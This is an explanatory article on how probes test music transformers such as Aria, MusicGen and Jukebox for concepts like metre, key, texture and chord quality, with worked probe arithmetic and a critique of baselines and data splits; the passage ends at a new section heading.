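# Probing music transformers for melody, texture and rhythm, and what conflicting probe readings mean

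## What are music transformers, and what do melody, texture and rhythm mean?

A music transformer is a neural network that takes in music as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and learns by predicting tokens that are missing from the sequence. Some of these networks generate music, while others only analyse it. Most of their training uses music without labels for melody or metre. To find out whether a network has learned such concepts anyway, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a musical label from the network's internal numbers.

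Two probes can give the same bars labels that seem to exclude each other. For example, one might output "melody with accompaniment" and the other "independent lines", or one C major and the other A minor. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026), in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers Are Localized and Controllable*, trained a key probe on a piano model called Aria and found that most of its errors on Bach chorales confused pairs like C major and A minor, which share all their notes. That result compares one probe with a fixed answer rather than with another probe. No published study seems to have counted how often music probes disagree passage by passage, so the evidence on that question is indirect. How much such a disagreement tells us depends on what information the network received and what the labels mean.

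### From music to tokens

*Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) was the first transformer to generate minute-long pieces with lasting structure. It represented piano performances as a sequence of four kinds of event: start a note (one token for each of 128 pitches), end a note (another 128), wait (100 lengths, in steps of 10 milliseconds) and set the loudness (32 levels). A minute of piano music came to about 2,000 tokens.

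With this scheme, the network must add up every wait between two notes to work out how far apart they are. Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried tokens of this kind in *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance* and saw unstable timing in fast passages. Their own model, Aria, which appeared in the key probe above, uses three tokens for each note: one for instrument, pitch and loudness together, one for the onset and one for the duration. The onset is measured from the start of the current five-second segment, so subtracting one onset from another gives the distance between two notes in the same segment.

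Aria's tokenizer discards key, tempo and time signature, and no token marks a bar line. So if a probe recovers the metre from Aria, either the network or the probe must have computed it from onsets, durations, pitches and loudness.

Other models use ABC notation, which writes music as plain text, with letters for notes and a vertical stroke for a bar line. As Yu and Xia explain in *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a tune opens with header lines for the metre and the key. For example, "M:6/8" means six eighth notes to the bar, and "K:A" means the key of A major. Chord names can also appear in quotation marks before the notes they accompany. ABC text therefore explicitly labels several of the things that a probe on Aria would have to recover.

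Recorded sound needs different treatment because it contains so much data. A four-minute song at CD quality has about ten million samples, as Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Jukebox*. A separate network, the codec, first compresses the recording by replacing each short stretch of sound with codes from a learned table. No single code stands for a note. In MusicGen, the model that Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) present in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*, the codec produces 50 steps a second with four codes at each step, each from a table of 2,048. The first code roughly approximates the sound, and each later one encodes the error that the previous ones left.

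### Layers, activations and prediction

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in Aria), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step computes three vectors for every position, called the query, the key (unrelated to musical keys) and the value. For position *i*, the weight on position *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in the query vector. Position *i* then receives the weighted average of the values, which can carry information about one note to the position of another. The feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately.

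Both steps add their result to the existing vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. A probe takes activations as its input.

After the last layer, a generating model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights. To compose, the program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. A mask prevents each position from using later ones, since otherwise the network could read the next token instead of predicting it. So an activation at the third note of a bar contains no information about the fourth beyond what the network can predict, and two probes applied a few notes apart receive different information.

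### Six models

Symbolic models read and write notes, while audio models work on recorded sound. Dhariwal and colleagues explain that notes are a much smaller space to model, but they limit the music to a fixed set of instruments and lose everything about the sound that notation does not capture. The six models below all have public weights, which researchers outside the original laboratory need to access the activations. This is probably why models from 2024 still appear in interpretability work from late 2026.

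Three of the six are symbolic. Aria has about 650 million parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on about 60,000 hours of solo piano recordings that software had transcribed into notes. During training, Bradshaw and colleagues randomly shifted pieces by up to five semitones (a semitone is the smallest step on a piano keyboard) and changed their speed by up to 20 per cent, so the training data included the same music in many keys and tempos. MuPT was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of ABC text and comes in sizes from 190 million to 4.23 billion parameters. In ordinary ABC, one instrument's whole part comes before the next. Qu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *MuPT* that models lost the alignment between parts in this format. They regrouped the text to put the first bar of every part together, then the second bar, and so on. ChatMusician began as LLaMA 2, a general language model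 with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it further on ABC scores and text about music, and kept LLaMA 2's ordinary text tokenizer (*ChatMusician*, 2024).

Jukebox is the oldest and largest of the audio models. It compresses sound at three levels of detail and generates the coarsest codes first, with a transformer of five billion parameters. MusicGen generates all four of its code streams with one transformer of up to 3.3 billion parameters. It delays each stream by one step more than the one before, so the four codes it predicts at each step belong to neighbouring moments spread over 60 milliseconds.

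Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) masked stretches of recordings and trained MERT to predict the codes that a codec gives for each masked stretch, along with a spectrum that brings out pitch by using the same number of frequency bands in every octave. MERT does not compose music. It uses the sound on both sides of the gap, so its activations, unlike those of the other five models, can depend on what comes later in the music.

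### The musical terms

Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, and rhythm is the pattern of when notes start and how long they last. Melody combines the two. *MelodyVis* (Miller, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) also requires that a melody be playable on a recorder, which sounds only one note at a time and so excludes chords. Scholars define melody in other ways too, and the same notes do not always count as melody under each definition.

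The beat is the regular pulse that a listener taps a foot to, and the tempo is its speed. Metre is the way beats group into bars and divide into shorter notes. Milne Publishing's *Compound Meters* distinguishes simple metres, in which each beat splits into two equal notes, from compound metres, in which it splits into three. A bar of 3/4 and a bar of 6/8 both hold six eighth notes, but 3/4 groups them into three beats of two and 6/8 groups them into two beats of three.

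Texture concerns how many lines, or voices, sound at once and how they relate. Brady and Gotham, in *Texture*, list four main kinds:

- Monophony is a single line with nothing under it.
- Heterophony is several variants of one melody at the same time.
- Homophony is several voices that move together harmonically. Either they all share one rhythm, as in a hymn, or one voice has the melody and the rest accompany it.
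- Polyphony, also known as counterpoint, is several voices with separate melodies and rhythms.

A piece can change texture as it goes, so a texture label applies to a passage more than to a whole work. The boundary between accompanied melody and polyphony is not sharply defined. Brady and Gotham mention differing rhythms in describing both, so the distinction depends on how independent the lower voices are. The terms are also used loosely. By the University of Iowa's definitions, homophony is strictly speaking a kind of polyphony, because it has more than one line. Two probes trained on data sets with different conventions could output "homophony" and "polyphony" for the same bars without contradicting each other.

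The remaining terms belong to harmony. A chord is a set of notes played together or in quick succession. Its root is the note it is built on, and its quality is the type of chord, such as major or minor. C major is C–E–G and A minor is A–C–E. A key consists of a central note, called the tonic, and a scale built on it. The mode is the type of scale, here major or minor. The fifth note of the scale is the dominant. Musicians hear the chord on the tonic as stable and the chord on the dominant as tense. Yu and Xia describe the step from dominant to tonic as the standard way to close a phrase, and a key can stay uncertain without that step.

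Relative keys, such as C major and A minor, have the same notes but different tonics, while parallel keys, such as C major and C minor, have the same tonic but different sets of notes. Silberschein and colleagues note that a change between parallel keys is immediately audible. The border between relative keys is blurred, and composers have long used chords common to both keys to move smoothly between them.

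### A constructed passage

The two bars below are invented to show how ambiguous the labels can be even for a few notes, and nobody has run a probe on them. The right hand holds one long note in each bar, first E, then G. The left hand plays six even eighth notes between the C below middle C and the A above it, all equally loud, and repeats them in the second bar.

| Eighth note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
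|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand, bar 1 | E | held | held | held | held | held |
| Right hand, bar 2 | G | held | held | held | held | held |
| Left hand, both bars | C | G | E | A | E | G |
| Beats in 3/4 | 1 | | 2 | | 3 | |
| Beats in 6/8 | 1 | | | 2 | | |

The start of each bar is clear, because the long note changes there and the left hand starts its figure again, but the division of the bar is ambiguous. Stress would normally settle it. Musical U's *Learn to Hear the 6/8 Time Signature* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that weight on the first and fourth eighth notes implies 6/8, while weight on the first, and perhaps the third and fifth, implies 3/4. This passage has no stresses, and the pitches don't settle the question either. The figure peaks on the fourth note (A), which suits 6/8, but its third and fifth notes are both E, which suits 3/4. The tempo depends on the choice.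 If an eighth note lasts a quarter of a second, the music goes at 120 beats a minute in 3/4 and at 80 in 6/8, so a tempo probe could correctly output either number.

The key is also ambiguous. The passage uses only C, E, G and A, which belong to several scales, including F major and G major. Of the major and natural minor keys that contain all four notes, only C major and A minor have their complete tonic chord in the passage. C major is the more likely of the two because C is the lowest note and opens each bar. But there is no B, which the dominant chord of either key needs, so C major remains unconfirmed. As a single chord, the four notes can equally be read as C major with an added sixth (root C, quality major) or A minor seventh (root A, quality minor).

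Metre and harmony also depend on each other here. Grouping the left hand's notes in threes gives C–G–E, a C major chord, and A–E–G, which starts on A and suggests A minor. Grouping them in twos puts the A off the beat, where it sounds like decoration. A metre probe and a key probe on this passage would therefore not give independent evidence.

The usual description of the texture would be a slow tune over a broken-chord accompaniment, and the exact repetition in the left hand supports this reading. But the hands have separate rhythms, and the left hand has a distinct shape and moves far more than the right, so an analyst could also call them two independent lines. Either hand could then be the melody, the right because it is higher and has the long notes, or the left because it has nearly all the activity. Both pass the recorder test of Miller and colleagues, since each hand plays one note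 at a time.

Whether the passage's metre and key stay ambiguous depends on the model's input format. Aria's format represents the passage as 14 notes, or 42 note tokens, with onsets at 0, 250, 500 milliseconds and so on, which leaves both the metre and the key open. For MusicGen, the same three seconds are 150 steps and 600 codes, and even the notes are implicit. MuPT and ChatMusician use ABC text, so whoever writes the passage down has to put "M:3/4" or "M:6/8" at the top and "K:C" or "K:Am" below it. The spacing can also reveal the metre, because ABC writers leave gaps between groups of notes that share a beam, and MuPT's tokenizer preserves the gaps. If a metre probe on MuPT outputs 6/8, the result may reflect only the header.

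A probe's result also depends on which token the activation comes from. After three left-hand notes, Aria has received only C, G and E, so a key probe has no basis for predicting A minor until the fourth note, A. Silberschein and colleagues took their activations from the last token of each bar, when the input includes the whole figure.

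## How is a probe for a musical concept trained and read?

To build a probe, researchers collect passages with known labels, run them through the music model and save the activations from one layer at the tokens they choose. They then train the probe to predict the labels from these activations, and test it on music it was not trained on. The music model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. The probe can therefore only use information that is already in the activations, though it may do some computing of its own to extract it.

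### Choosing the passages

Some researchers synthesise their passages. For *Do music generation models encode music theory?* (2024), Wei, Freeman and colleagues wrote programs that produce short clips, varying one musical property while holding the others fixed. This makes the labels certain but the music very plain.

Others use real or specially composed music. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) probes for Alberti bass, a left-hand pattern that plays the notes of each chord one after another, much like the left hand in the constructed passage above. A pianist composed 30 excerpts with this pattern for the study. The examples of contrapuntal texture were 30 excerpts from Bach fugues. For both concepts, the negative examples were random excerpts from a collection of piano performances.

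The choice of negatives matters because a probe learns whatever separates the two sets. Bach fugues differ from most piano music in period, harmony and texture, so a probe trained this way could be detecting Bach's style. Foscarin and colleagues raise a similar problem with their Alberti excerpts, which all have quite simple harmony. They studied a convolutional network that identifies composers, not a transformer, but the same problem applies to any architecture.

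### One vector per passage, bar or note

A passage produces far more activations than a small classifier can handle. For Jukebox, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021), in *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, put the total for a 24-second clip at over 10 gigabytes: 4,800 numbers at each of 72 layers, about 345 times a second. They averaged over time, which left about one megabyte. This step, mean pooling, replaces the vectors at *T* positions with

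*h* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T) / *T*

Mean pooling discards the order of the vectors, because their average is the same in any order. Some information about order remains, because attention has already mixed information about earlier notes into each vector. Six of the 19 chord progressions in Wei and colleagues' data use the same four chords in different orders. A probe on mean-pooled Jukebox activations still identified 97 per cent of all progressions, so it can't have regularly confused those six.

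Averaging also hides where in the passage the information was. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) notes that a probe on pooled activations can show that the key is recoverable, but not how key-related concepts are organised over time. In its frame-by-frame analysis, the most salient local concept for key was the subdominant, the fourth degree of the scale.

The tokenizer also affects how the average is weighted. In the constructed passage, the left hand plays 12 of the 14 notes, so it supplies 86 per cent of the average over Aria's note tokens. MusicGen's steps are equally spaced in time, and the long right-hand notes sound during all of them. A melody probe would receive a rather different average from each model, regardless of what the models had learned about melody.

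The main alternative is to keep only the vector at the last token. In a causal model, which masks later positions, this is the only position with access to the whole passage. For this reason, *What Makes a Good Layer?* (Kanatas, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used the final token to get one vector per clip from MusicGen, and mean pooling for models like MERT that use context from both sides. But the last token also has access to whatever came before the passage, so a key probe may be right about an ambiguous bar because an earlier bar was clear. Running the same bar alone removes that context and may change the reading.

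The last vector may retain little of a passage even when the model has access to all of it, because the model uses that vector mainly to predict the next token. The best evidence comes from text models. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive passage above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. The last token averaged 0.764, against 0.780 for the best rule. The gap was larger on six concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113.

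Some labels, such as "this note belongs to the melody", require one vector per note. For mode and key, Silberschein and colleagues kept one vector per bar, which gave them 3,176 training examples.

### The linear probe, with an example

Suppose the probe should distinguish minor (1) from major (0). A linear probe computes a score *s* from the activation *h* and turns it into a probability *p*:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

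*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. With an invented activation of three entries, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), weights *w* = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* = −0.3, the score is

*s* = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6

and the probability is about 0.65. The reading is "minor", but not a confident one. (Whether such probes are right 65 per cent of the time when they output 0.65 is a question of calibration.)

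Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, each step adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)*h* to *w*, where *y* is the correct label, 1 or 0. If the passage is in minor, *y* − *p* is about 0.35. One step of size 0.1 changes *w* to about (0.87, 0.36, −0.58) and *b* to about −0.26, which raises the probability for this passage from 0.65 to 0.69. The algorithm repeats this over all the training passages until the weights barely change.

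The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Adding *a* times *w* to the activation gives

*w* · (*h* + *aw*) + *b* = *s* + *a*(*w* · *w*) = 0.6 + 1.16*a*

because 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 1.16. With *a* = 1 the score rises to 1.76 and the probability to 0.85. With *a* at about −0.52 the score falls to zero, and the probe is undecided. No other change of the same length raises the score as much as a change along *w*. This is why researchers use probe weights as directions for steering, although a higher probe score does not by itself mean that the model will write more minor-key music.

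### Several classes, and tempo

With more than two labels, the probe has a weight vector and a constant for each class *c*:

*s*_c = *w*_c · *h* + *b*_c

The reading is the class with the highest score. To get probabilities, the probe divides exp(*s*_c) by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. For any two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is then

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

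so the direction from one key to another is the difference between their weight vectors. Silberschein and colleagues built their steering directions from such differences.

The probabilities in a multi-class probe add up to one, so a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others. A single texture probe therefore labels the same bars as either homophonic or polyphonic, but two separate binary probes can both give positive results for them, even if each is well trained.

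Tempo is a number, so the probe outputs its score directly as the estimate, and training minimises the squared error. The usual measure is *R*², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. *R*² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the mean.

Wei and colleagues trained their tempo probe on the middle 70 per cent of the tempos between 50 and 210 beats a minute, and tested it on the slowest and fastest 15 per cent to see whether it generalises to new tempos. But the test tempos form two widely separated groups, so a probe can get a high *R*² just by telling slow clips from fast ones. A probe that output 74 for every slow clip and 186 for every fast one would score about 0.96, even though it never left its training range and could not tell 55 from 70. A high *R*² on this test is therefore only weak evidence that a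 probe can distinguish similar tempos.

### Linear or MLP?

An MLP probe inserts a hidden layer:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*s* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The maximum applies to each entry of *z* separately. Castellon and colleagues call this design, with 512 hidden units, a one-layer MLP, while Wei and colleagues, who follow their protocol, call what seems to be the same probe a two-layer MLP.

A hidden layer lets a probe detect some concepts that a linear probe cannot. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 when the upper voice rises and −1 when it falls, and a second entry does the same for the lower voice. A linear probe cannot detect contrary motion, in which the voices move in opposite directions, from these two entries. Its scores for the two contrary cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2*b*, and so do its scores for the two parallel cases, so the probe cannot give both contrary cases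 positive scores and both parallel cases negative scores. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and max(0, −*x*₁ − *x*₂). Their sum is 0 for contrary motion and 2 for parallel motion.

The MLP probe would be perfectly accurate here, but the activation contains only the direction of each voice, and the probe itself computes the relation between them. This is the main reason to prefer a linear probe. If a linear probe succeeds, the activation contains the concept, or something closely correlated with it, in a simple form.

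Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give two further arguments for linear probes. First, a neural classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its final layer, so a linear probe suits that layer well. Second, a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise its training labels, whatever the activations contain. For 18 keys and Aria's activations of 1,536 numbers, a linear probe has about 28,000 parameters, while an MLP probe with 512 hidden units has about 800,000. Control tasks, which use random labels, measure how much a probe can memorise.

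There is also a reasonable case for the MLP, because transformers are nonlinear and their middle layers don't have to store concepts in linear form. In the example, a later feed-forward step could combine the two voices just as the probe did, so the model could use information about contrary motion that a linear probe would miss.

It is probably safest to train both a linear probe and an MLP probe. Agarwal did this for text models, and left a concept out of the main statistical ranking if the MLP probe beat the linear one by 0.03 AUROC or more. On some of the hardest concepts the MLP probe did worse because it overfitted. A paper that mixes results from the two kinds of probe should say so. Wei and colleagues describe training both, but their results for the transformer layers of Jukebox and MusicGen all come from MLP probes. Those results show that the concepts are decodable, but not that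 they are linearly decodable.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers call the weights of a linear probe a concept activation vector, or CAV, when they treat them as the direction of a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which used CAVs to test image classifiers, warns that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. It recommends repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random negative examples, and checking that the results are consistent.

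A CAV varies less between runs when it is trained with more random examples as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so four times as many examples should halve the typical deviation. Their experiments covered images, text and tables, but not music.

The best weights for detecting a concept may also differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, and more data does not fix this. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the loudness of the passage, plus 1 if the passage is in minor, and the second entry is the loudness alone. The weights (1, −1) cancel the loudness and separate the modes perfectly. But a change from major to minor at constant loudness moves the activation by (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights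 to the activation would therefore also lower the second entry by 1, even though that entry depends only on loudness.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this on image models into which they had introduced known concepts. Classifier weights were better at separating examples with the concept from those without it, but the difference between the two groups' average activations was closer to the true direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, likewise found in three text models that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering. Two music probes can therefore have quite different weight vectors even if they give every passage the same label.

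Many researchers standardise activations before training a probe, subtracting the mean of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised numbers. To use them on the original activations, one has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its entry, which changes the direction of the weight vector.

### Testing on new pieces

Researchers can learn very little from a probe's accuracy on its training passages. A linear probe on Aria's activations can perfectly fit any two-way labelling of up to 1,537 passages, unless the activations happen to line up in a special way. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data for testing, and how they divide it matters.

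If researchers assign excerpts to the training and test sets at random, excerpts from one piece can end up in both. A probe trained on the first bar of the constructed passage could then label the second bar from the repeated left-hand figure, without having learned anything general about metre or key. Keeping all excerpts from a piece in the same set prevents this, and transposed copies of the piece should go in that set too.

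Even when no piece appears in both the training and test data, the two sets can share artists, which Kanatas and colleagues warn can substantially distort results. For key detection, Castellon and colleagues kept artists separate when they divided their training data to tune the probes. *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) goes further by training key probes on songs from several genres and testing them on a separate collection of 604 electronic dance tracks.

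The right way to divide data into training and test sets depends on the label. *BMdataset* (2026) describes probes for composer and style on scores written in LilyPond, a text notation. It uses one averaged vector per file and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. A composer probe needs the same composers in both sets, but this overlap is a weakness for a style probe, which could predict the period from features specific to a composer.

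### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, and results can differ greatly between layers. Kanatas and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a layer across 12 music models. On average, the final layer scored 4.3 percentage points below the best layer for each task, and the middle layer scored 2.1 points below it.

Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose the probes on all 48 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the test set has 200 passages. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 48 probes would score about 77 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, though not zero.

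The remedy is to choose settings on a third portion of the data, the validation set. Castellon and colleagues tried 216 combinations of probe settings for each task and representation, chose the best one on validation data and only then computed its test score. Wei and colleagues report the best layer for each concept but don't say which portion of the data they used to choose it, so their scores may be slightly too high. To avoid a related bias towards whichever pooling rule eventually won, Agarwal chose each model's layer on training data using plain mean pooling.

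### What counts as a good score?

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest one ignores the activations and always outputs the most common label in the data. If 95 per cent of the passages are homophonic, this majority-class baseline is 95 per cent accurate. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that the baseline's error approaches zero as class imbalance becomes extreme.

The key-detection results of Castellon and colleagues show why a probe's score should be compared with that of a constant answer as well as with chance. There are 24 major and minor keys, so a uniform random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. But always answering "F minor" scores 15.0 out of 100, because the test data has many pieces in F minor and the measure gives partial credit for near misses such as the relative key. The Jukebox probe scored 66.7, while probes on three other pretrained music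 models scored between 12.8 and 14.9, which looks well above chance but is no better than the constant answer.

Another probe in the same paper was trained on chroma features, which measure how much sound falls on each of the 12 pitch classes and require no trained music model. It scored 56.5. So most of the Jukebox probe's score could be reached from a fairly simple summary of the recording, and using Jukebox's activations added about 10 points.

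Silberschein and colleagues report a peak accuracy of 82.1 per cent for mode, against a chance level they give as 50 per cent, but note that the classes might be imbalanced. Their separate experiment on cadences used 184 prompts from major chorales and 91 from minor ones. If the bars in the probe's test data had the same proportions, always answering "major" would be right 67 per cent of the time, and the probe's lead over the baseline would shrink from 32 points to 15. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, corrects for this because any constant answer to a two-way question scores 50 per cent.

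## What do probes find about rhythm, pitch and chords?

In 2021, Castellon and colleagues published one of the earliest probing studies of a music generator. They trained probes on Jukebox to test whether a network that had learned to generate recordings would also be useful for analysing them. The probes covered four tasks: key, genre, emotion and descriptive tags. Jukebox's activations averaged 69.9 out of 100, against 53.7 for the best of three other pretrained models. The gap was widest for key, where the other models did no better than always giving the same answer. Two of them had been trained on tags, none of which concerned key. The third had been trained partly on transposed copies of the same music, which probably made it insensitive to key.

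Purpose-built key detectors were still well ahead, scoring 79.6 against Jukebox's 66.7. The models also differed in size and in the amount of music they were trained on, so the study could not establish why Jukebox did better than the other models. It also provided little evidence about individual concepts, because musical properties tend to occur together in real recordings and a probe for one can succeed by detecting another.

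### Seven synthetic data sets

Wei and colleagues built their SynTheory collection in 2024 to remove such shortcuts. Each of its seven data sets isolates one concept:

| Concept | Labels | Clips | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 50 to 210 beats a minute | 4,025 | Click sound, starting point |
| Time signature | 8 signatures | 1,200 | Click sound, reverb, starting point |
| Notes | 12 pitch classes | 9,936 | Octave, instrument |
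| Intervals (distances between two notes) | 12 sizes | 39,744 | Root, instrument, together or in turn |
| Scales | 7 types | 15,456 | Root, instrument, up or down |
| Chords | 4 qualities | 13,248 | Root, instrument, which note is lowest |
| Chord progressions | 19 sequences | 20,976 | Key, instrument |

The five tonal sets use 92 synthesised instruments and a steady rhythm. The two rhythmic sets contain only clicks, played in one of five sounds such as a woodblock or a drum kit. For tempo, the program generated clicks in 4/4 at each of 161 whole-number speeds and started each clip at five random points. For time signature, it kept the speed at 120 beats a minute and added three levels of reverb, which made the task harder.

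In every rhythmic clip, the first beat of the bar has a different click from the others, so a time-signature probe can succeed by detecting how often that click returns. Real music often marks the bar less plainly, and the constructed passage in the first section has no stresses at all. We therefore could not infer from a perfect score on these clips whether a probe could choose between 3/4 and 6/8 in that passage.

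The tempo clips also allow a shortcut. Wei and colleagues trimmed every clip to four seconds, which leaves room for three or four clicks at 50 beats a minute and about 14 at 210. After averaging over time, a probe could estimate the tempo from the density of clicks, without any representation of a regular pulse. Such a probe would also work on speeds outside its training range, so the test on unfamiliar tempos rules out memorised speeds but not this shortcut.

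### The scores

The table gives *R*² for tempo and accuracy for everything else. The last three columns are baselines that do not involve a music transformer.

| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen, small | MusicGen, medium | MusicGen, large | MusicGen's codec | Chroma | Combined handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.951 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Intervals | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.997 |
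| Scales | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Chords | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Progressions | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Tempo | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.847 | 0.947 |
| Time signature | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.914 | 0.929 | 0.701 | 0.878 | 0.936 |

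All the transformer scores are far above chance, which is 12.5 per cent for time signature and about 5 per cent for progressions. Jukebox scores higher than the three MusicGen models on every concept except intervals, where it ties with the smallest. The smallest MusicGen scores higher than the two larger ones, although larger versions follow text prompts better and produce better music. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model may encode the concepts more efficiently.

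Some of these differences amount to very few clips. The time-signature test set is 15 per cent of 1,200 clips, or 180, so the gap between the best and worst MusicGen scores (0.911 and 0.883) is five clips. Jukebox's lead over the handcrafted features is 30 clips, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the 1,200 clips cover only 120 combinations of signature, click and reverb, each with ten starting points. If the researchers divided the clips at random, nearly every test clip had close copies in the training set.

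### What the handcrafted features show

The handcrafted features are standard summaries of a recording that need no training. Besides chroma, they include the energy in each frequency band and a compact description of the spectrum's shape. Wei and colleagues took each feature's mean and standard deviation over time, along with how fast it changes, and combined them. A probe on this summary averaged 0.936, ahead of the medium and large MusicGen models and just behind the small one. It beat all three on notes, intervals, scales and chords.

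This greatly weakens the claim that MusicGen "encodes music theory". The claim is true in the sense that the concepts are decodable from its activations, but they are about equally decodable from a description of the sound that contains no theory. The probe can learn from the labels which combinations of frequencies make a minor chord, so a high score on the activations shows that the transformer has kept enough information about the sound for a probe to do the same. The score does not show whether the transformer itself distinguishes minor chords from major ones, because on clips this simple, a network that did so and one that merely preserved the spectrum would both score close to 1.

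Chroma averaged over the clip identifies 98.9 per cent of scales, even though C major and A natural minor, for example, contain the same seven notes and telling them apart should require some sense of which note is the tonic. The average probably works because a scale played from tonic to tonic includes the tonic twice, which gives it extra weight. A probe that relies on this would be of little use for telling relative keys apart in real pieces.

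The transformers have a clearer advantage on concepts that unfold over time. Jukebox beats the combined features by 17 points on time signature and by 10 on chord progressions, which is consistent with attention preserving some information about order despite the averaging. The gap on chord progressions is larger between MusicGen's codec and its transformer. The codec's vectors each describe a short stretch of sound, and a probe on their average identifies only 33 per cent of progressions, compared with 87 per cent or more after the transformer has processed the codes. On tempo, however, the codec already scores 0.947, and the transformer adds at most 0.022.

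The comparison is slightly uneven because Wei and colleagues searched many probe settings for the handcrafted features, but used fixed settings for the transformer probes and chose only the layer. They conclude that the field needs harder tests, such as clips that vary in chord progression and tempo at once.

### How much depends on the MLP

Wei and colleagues' scores for the transformers all come from MLP probes. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, also tried linear ones on the large MusicGen:

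| Concept | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.761 | 0.866 |
| Intervals | 0.618 | 0.972 |
| Scales | 0.158 | 0.905 |
| Chords | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Progressions | 0.725 | 0.901 |
| Tempo | 0.972 | 0.965 |
| Time signature | 0.729 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.929 |

The linear probe does as well as the MLP on tempo but is barely above chance (0.143) on scales. The researchers left out logistic regression because some of those probes failed to converge, so a better-tuned linear probe might narrow the gap with the MLP.

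Scales may be so hard for a linear probe because telling the types apart requires detecting combinations of notes. Suppose an activation only listed which of the 12 pitch classes had sounded. Each type of scale has seven notes and occurs equally often on all 12 roots, so every pitch class appears in 7/12 of the clips of every type. The average activation would then be the same for all seven types. A linear probe's average score for a type depends only on that type's average activation, so no linear probe could separate the types. An MLP could, because its hidden units can respond to combinations of notes.

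The same argument applies to the four chord qualities, since each chord has three notes and occurs on all 12 roots. Yet the linear probe identified chord quality correctly 83 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. MusicGen's activations must therefore contain more information about chords than a list of pitch classes does. This result is better evidence that MusicGen represents chord quality than the MLP's 99 per cent is, though the probe could be detecting how rough each chord sounds.

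Zhao and colleagues' own probe is nonlinear and repeatedly gives more weight to the directions in the activation that most affect its predictions. It scored 0.942 overall on averaged activations but only 0.776 on the last token alone. For scales, the score fell from 0.956 to 0.546. MusicGen evidently doesn't store all its information about a clip at the last token.

### From clicks to real recordings

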